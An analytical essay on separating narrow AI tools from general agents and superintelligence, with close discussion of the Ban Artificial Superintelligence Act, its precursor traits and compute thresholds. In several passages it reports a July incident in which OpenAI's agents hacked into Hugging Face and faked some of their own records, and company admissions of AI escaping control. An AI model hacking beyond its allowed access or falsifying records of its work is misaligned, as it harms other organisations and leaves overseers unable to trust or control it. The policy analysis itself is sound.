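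An AI that can choose actions is also better at answering questions, because it can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help.

The economic prediction has held up well. By 2026, leading AI companies were building general agents, and OpenAI's agents did work ranging from updating customer records to solving open mathematical problems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies are making their models more agent-like because customers want this.

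But agents haven't replaced tools everywhere. Specialised programs for breast screening and weather forecasting still only produce a score or a forecast, and there would be little to gain from letting them do more. X's ranking system orders billions of posts without human approval but can do nothing else, which shows that a company can automate decisions without building a general agent. Gwern's argument about speed explains why companies automate decisions, but it isn't a reason to use a general system to do so.

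The technical prediction is harder to judge because Gwern defines action so broadly. Models that write out long chains of reasoning and use more computation on harder problems have done much better than earlier ones, as he would have expected. But he also counts attention, a transformer's way of weighing some inputs more than others, as action. By that standard AlphaFold has some agency, although it can only output a protein structure. An AI can gain a lot from choosing how to compute an answer without being able to send emails or run programs on other people's computers.

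His argument that an agent can always match a tool also depends on the agent learning when not to act. The July agents didn't learn this, and they attacked Hugging Face even though they gained nothing from it.

Drexler partly answers the economic argument. He accepts that fast decisions are an advantage in battles and markets, so people will hand many of those to AI. Strategic decisions, he argues, are slower and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it, so they have much less reason to give up control. That is plausible for a merger or a declaration of war, but the Hugging Face attack grew out of thousands of small technical decisions that no executive would have thought to reserve for a person.

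Gwern wrote that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them would always be there. His prediction is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies will stick to tools voluntarily, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a law could make them do so.

### Joining narrow parts into a general agent

Even if every company built only tools, someone could connect them into an agent. A program might prompt a language model for the next step towards a goal, carry out the step, give the model the result and repeat. Karnofsky thought tools were practical because programmers can separate calculating a plan from executing it, but that separation also makes it possible for another programmer to add the execution back.

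Better tools would also make any agent built from them more capable. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that plan well but don't act could make later agents more dangerous, because the planning ability would already be available to them. Scientist AI has this problem too, since Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not prevent people from using its Predictor inside an agent.

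Aguirre wants people to combine AI systems, as long as they can monitor what passes between the parts. Each part would be far from AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. For example, a design service could send drawings to a testing service but couldn't place orders, and a person would read the test results and decide what to build. A mistake in either service would do limited damage because neither could act outside the system.

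Such limits work only while somebody controls the connections, and a developer loses that control once people download their own copies. Aguirre would therefore restrict the public release of powerful systems. This would reduce the danger of misuse, but it would also give more power to the few organisations that run the models. Aguirre suggests public or non-profit AI developers as one way to spread that power.

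### Falling behind a rival

A country that builds only tools might lose to one that builds superintelligence. Aguirre replies that nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because uncontrolled superintelligence would take power from the country that built it. He proposes that the United States launch a project on the scale of the Apollo programme to develop secure chips, software with provable safety properties and AI for science.

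Whether he is right depends on how likely the winner is to stay in control. Suppose a rival will build superintelligence whatever this country does. If this country races too, it has a chance w of getting there first, and whoever gets there first has a chance q of keeping control. Winning with control is worth V more than letting the rival win with control. But racing makes both sides hurry, which raises the chance of losing control by d, and losing control costs L compared with a controlled win for the rival. Racing is then the better choice if

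q × w × V > d × L

If q and w are both one half and d is 5 percentage points, racing makes sense only if losing control would be less than five times as bad as winning would be good. Almost anyone would consider human extinction worse than that. But a leader who thinks haste adds almost no risk would conclude from the same formula that racing makes sense.

The calculation also assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If the rival would stop after verifying that others had, an agreement would be better for both sides than a race. Karnofsky argued similarly that a developer reckless enough to release an untested agent to gain power would probably ignore safety research too, so the useful response is security that prevents the release.

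Aguirre's reply is weaker for agents that fall short of superintelligence. A country could plausibly keep control of agents that find flaws in an enemy's computers, and such agents would give it a real advantage. A limit on superintelligence would therefore be easier to defend on national security grounds than a limit on all general agents.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre accepts that curing diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". How much longer depends on whether medicine is limited by a lack of intelligence or mainly by a lack of data and time, which is disputed. He argues that waiting is still the better bet, because humanity can build superintelligence later if it learns to do so safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. That last claim is too strong, since about 60 million people die each year and a later cure would not help those who had already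 died.

Suppose superintelligence would halve the nearly 10 million annual deaths from cancer, and stopping delayed this by ten years. The delay would lead to about 50 million deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, it would be expected to save more lives than that if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths, and the reduction would have to be more than about 7 points.

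These figures count only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. So would any cures that researchers found with narrow tools in the meantime, since fewer people would die during the delay. The case for waiting also depends on someone learning how to control superintelligence in those ten years. Otherwise, people would have died waiting and the danger would be as great as before.

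## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: where a law would draw the line

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is a US congressional bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim. A law that can send people to prison has to define what it forbids more precisely than Karnofsky and Aguirre needed to define "tool" and "highly capable".

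### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

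The bill they introduced three weeks later narrows the first kind of system to those that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The summary's wording would have banned AGI too, because a system that only matches people across many tasks is AGI by several definitions. The new wording is still far below Bostrom's standard of an intellect much better than the most gifted people at nearly everything. A system slightly better than people at 60 per cent of tasks could meet the bill's definition, and which systems it covers depends greatly on whether "people" means average adults or leading experts.

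The bill also bans less capable systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine, explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Together with Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), its account shows that they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
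- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Any one of these is enough for the ban to apply. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, so the ban would cover internal tests like the ones behind OpenAI's July incident.

Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

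training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. PoET-2, the protein model with 182 million weights, would need about 9 quadrillion tokens to reach it.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit their plans before development and get approval before release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

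A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act sets its highest fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

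The ban on precursor traits would continue after the pause ends, so even a company with a charter could not offer a model that can automate AI research.

### Four systems under the bill

The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow systems. Roll Call reports that Casar told journalists the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Narrow systems are protected only by implication, if they fall outside the definitions and below the computing threshold, as most do. The table shows how the reported wording would apply to systems from earlier sections.

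| System | Superintelligence? | Precursor trait? | Covered by the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara, the mammogram reader | No | No | No |
| X's feed ranker | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| AlphaFold | No | Unclear | No |
| GPT-6.2 | Unclear | Yes | Almost certainly |

Transpara is the easy case because it gives a scan a risk score, which doesn't help anyone build a weapon or a better AI.

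X's ranker can shift political opinions, but it has no plan to undermine a government, so it doesn't meet the second definition. The trait about modifying its own functions is slightly hard to judge, because X trains the live model continuously and nobody approves each change to its weights. But X's training software makes those changes, and they only update predictions about posts. Continuous training also makes the computing threshold hard to apply. If a company trained a ranker on 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the running total would pass 10²⁵ operations in under ten months, although the ranker would still only rank posts. Regulators would have to decide whether to count from the start of training or from the last major version.

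AlphaFold could have the weapons trait, since knowing a protein's shape might help somebody studying a toxin. If "uplift" means any help at all, AlphaFold has the trait, and so do many textbooks. If it means a large increase in what a malicious person could do, AlphaFold probably doesn't have it, but a specialised model for designing viruses might. Ganglani suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen could count as superintelligence under the second definition. That seems wrong, because the definition as reported requires a system to plan and carry out the destruction itself, but the model would probably still have the weapons trait.

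The general-purpose model could well be banned. Models of this kind have already shown at least two of the traits, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July and faked some of their own records. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. It is debatable whether GPT-6.2 is also superintelligent under the first definition. Axios reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, the September summary would have covered it. Ganglani thought in mid-October that no model came close to either version, but that hardly matters under this bill, since a single trait is enough for a ban.

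The traits therefore draw a different line from the one between narrow and general AI. An AI system trained only to break into computers would be illegal however narrow it was, while a general model with none of the traits would be legal after the pause if its developer had a charter and it did not beat people at most tasks. This is a sensible way to target danger, because the July attack needed hacking skill more than breadth, but it makes the bill much broader than its title suggests.

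### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies are losing control of their products and should not be allowed to make them more powerful. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites the July incident and writes that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking other companies. Casar says the technology is "less regulated than the average food truck".

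The sponsors also point to the companies' own commitments. Meta had written that it would "stop development" of a system it could not operate safely, OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause training or delay release if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office thinks none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did pause some training after July, but the pause came after the damage, and OpenAI alone decides when it ends. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

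Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and thinks nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support carries some weight because they presumably benefit financially when their employers succeed. It is evidence that some insiders take claim 4 seriously, but not that the bill's definitions are good.

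The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach".

### Would it ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill would criminalise current AI for what future systems might do. The evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen grants that people could argue over whether the doubling in the pace of improvement that METR estimates for Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But a system that automates research has the trait even if it doesn't greatly accelerate it.

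The bill would cover the leading general models, as Schlangen says. It also reaches beyond the companies that make them, because "possess" and "deploy" could describe a hospital that runs one on its own computers. Ganglani reassures people who build applications on top of AI that they aren't the target. The sponsors may well intend this, but the wording Reason quotes does not guarantee it.

The objection about "what tomorrow's AI might do" is weaker, because hacking and help with weapons are dangerous now, whether or not they lead to superintelligence. The objection applies much better to the AI-research trait, since that ability does little direct harm and matters mainly because of what it could produce.

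Companies might be able to keep their models by removing the banned abilities under the department's supervision. This may be feasible for weapons, because few customers need detailed knowledge of pathogens. The ability to do AI research is much harder to remove, because much of that research consists of writing, testing and correcting software, which many customers also pay for these models to do. A model that could no longer speed up AI research would probably be poor at programming.

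Under the bill as written, we would therefore lose the best of today's general models. That makes K, the loss from stopping in the first section's inequality, much larger than it would be under a ban on superintelligence alone. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the bill for this reason, citing lost medical and economic gains. Its economic argument is strong. The medical loss is harder to estimate, because AlphaFold and AI breast screening would probably remain legal and clinical trials would take just as long with or without the bill, but researchers would lose models that can read papers, write code and design proteins.

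Other critics think "superintelligence" is too vague for a criminal law. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good answer for a licensing system, in which a company can ask the regulator before it builds anything, but it is less convincing when the penalty is prison, because people need to know in advance what would be a crime. The department's rules could partly clarify this, but the ban on precursor traits may apply before they are written.

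Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement official US policy and support it with export controls, but the pause would begin at once, while a treaty could take years. President Donald Trump sees AI as a race with China and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aguirre replies that nobody would win such a race, but his argument doesn't apply to every model above 10²⁵ operations, because the owners of many such models plainly can control and use them.

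### A narrower bill

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might win some Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that the term appears there only once, without a definition. Ganglani notes that even an automatic search for better training settings, which engineers use routinely, is a weak form of recursive self-improvement.

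A skinny bill that reused the AI-research trait would still be broad, because that trait is the hardest to remove from a general model. Congress could instead restrict an activity, for example by forbidding companies to let AI systems design and train their successors without human approval at set stages. Customers could keep using a model that writes good code, but its developer would face limits on using it to build the next one. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal work to enforce this, and approval could become a formality if AI produced changes faster than people could understand them. Even so, the rule would target the process that might lead to superintelligence, and it would restrict everyone else much less than a ban on the trait would.

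### Other places to draw the line

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold than the bill: AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. It opens with praise for what AI tools could do for health and prosperity, and nobody could reasonably read it as banning GPT-6.2. It is therefore closer than the bill to the position that society should keep its AI tools and stop short of superintelligence. But because it is a short public appeal, its signatories did not have to settle how an inspector would recognise a system about to cross the threshold.

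Legislators often use computing power for that purpose, since a company can measure it before training begins.

| Proposal or law | Training operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ or more | Pause, then a charter |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties |
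| S. 2938 (2025) | Above 10²⁶ | Federal testing |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four in force. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. The EU uses almost the same number as Sanders and Casar, but to decide which models need closer attention rather than which ones companies must stop building. The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so a very large weather model would not count.

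S. 2938 is an American bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Including autonomy brings the definition closer to Aguirre's three properties and might exclude a system that only answered questions. The bill would set up a testing programme to gather evidence before Congress decided on permanent rules. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arrive, possibly including nationalisation.

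The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name in 2012, proposes the strictest limit. Its 2025 draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². It would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because a fixed cap weakens as methods improve. A limit this low can catch narrow systems. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so its developers would have needed an exemption, though they would have been well under a limit of 10²⁵.

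No single number separates narrow from general AI, because training operations measure how much computation went into a model, not what it can do. A threshold helps regulators decide which systems to examine first, but they would then have to test those systems for breadth, autonomy and particular dangerous abilities.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest Americans favour caution about superintelligence and are fairly comfortable with specialised uses of AI. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 64 per cent thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who never want superintelligence built and people who may be eager for it once it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for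 limits on AI, and few people would object to a condition as reasonable as "safe and controllable".

Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in a survey that year. Eighty per cent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent said it should develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. But the question did not specify the rules, and someone can support safety rules without supporting a ban.

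In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much of a role AI should play in various tasks. About three-quarters accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and two-thirds in developing new medicines, while 73 per cent wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith. Pew asked about uses, not types of system, and a general model could do all three jobs. None of these polls asked people to choose between keeping general models and having only specialised ones, and all took place before the July incident.
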